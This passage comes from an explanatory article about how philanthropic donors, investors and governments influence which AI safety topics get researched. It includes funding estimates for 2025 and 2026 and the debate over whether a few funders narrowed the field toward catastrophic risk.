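Foundations and governments influence research topics more openly than member companies do, and with far more money. Open Philanthropy publishes its 21 research areas, so anyone can criticize them, but Stanford's center doesn't publish which themes its members picked. However, professors can turn down a member company's suggestion and still keep its fee, but they get no grant from Open Philanthropy if they disagree with its staff.

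Some safety donors have also had a financial stake in Anthropic, whose models safety researchers study. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large safety donor, led the company's first large funding round in May 2021, according to its announcement. The announcement also listed as investors Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which now gives grants under the name Macroscopic. These donors may have invested because they cared about safety, and Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and liability laws that could cost AI companies money.

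Governments may want people to use chatbots even though they don't sell them. The UK government presented the Alignment Project partly as a way to encourage "trust and public confidence in AI" while it brings AI into public services. A finding that a system is unsafe for hospitals could be as awkward for a minister as for the system's developer.

### Did a few donors narrow the field?

A few donors provide most of the philanthropic money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives rough estimates, some of which count the same money twice.

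| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving provided a little over 70 percent of the 2025 total, which includes the smaller funders on the list. Its $400 million was more than 500 times the estimated yearly fees at Stanford's safety center, though much of it went to organizations outside universities. If the 2026 forecasts are right, its share will fall to about 56 percent.

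Critics say that such donors have concentrated the field on catastrophic risk. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, argued in Wired in 2022 that research priorities follow funding, and that wealthy supporters of effective altruism had drawn attention to speculative future systems and away from people whom existing ones already harm. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money.)

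Defenders reply that the donors funded work on problems others neglected. Open Philanthropy has long considered how neglected a cause is before funding it, and few universities or government agencies supported work on misaligned AI when it began. The counts in *Whose Safety?* are consistent with this defense in 2020, when AI ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by about nine to one. By 2025 there were slightly more safety papers than ethics papers, so safety as a whole is no longer neglected compared with ethics.

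Open Philanthropy supported both popular safety research and work on problems that are still neglected. Hardly any of the conference papers counted dealt with control or with models deliberately built to misbehave, and three of the foundation's eight favorite research areas in 2025 are close to these subjects. But a third of all its areas concerned model transparency, and interpretability was already the largest safety topic at the conferences.

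The critics have a stronger case about what the donors left out. Threats to users' thinking and mental health are also very neglected, and *Brainrot* found them almost absent from leading AI conferences. Donors who cared only about neglect would have reason to fund research on them. Leaving it out makes sense if donors also think catastrophic risks matter far more, and the two sides really disagree about that judgment.

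Large donors can give other views some weight without giving up control of their money. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had separate groups recommend grants in a main track, a "freedom" track and a "fairness" track, and added their recommendations together. A university center could similarly let a second group of professors, with different interests, spend part of its membership fees.

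New donors may also change which safety topics get funded. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists AI's effects on young people among its interests. Other safety donors have mostly ignored this subject, and the foundation has an obvious financial interest in it. A good test of how far that financial interest limits its grants will be whether it funds independent studies of teenagers who use ChatGPT.

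None of these figures measures how many papers on each topic exist because of a given donor. Researchers could start with NSF's program, because it required winners to name NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in their papers. The donors could also see the losing proposals. Comparing what winners and losers published before and after the awards would show whether the grants changed anyone's topic or only helped people continue work they had already chosen.
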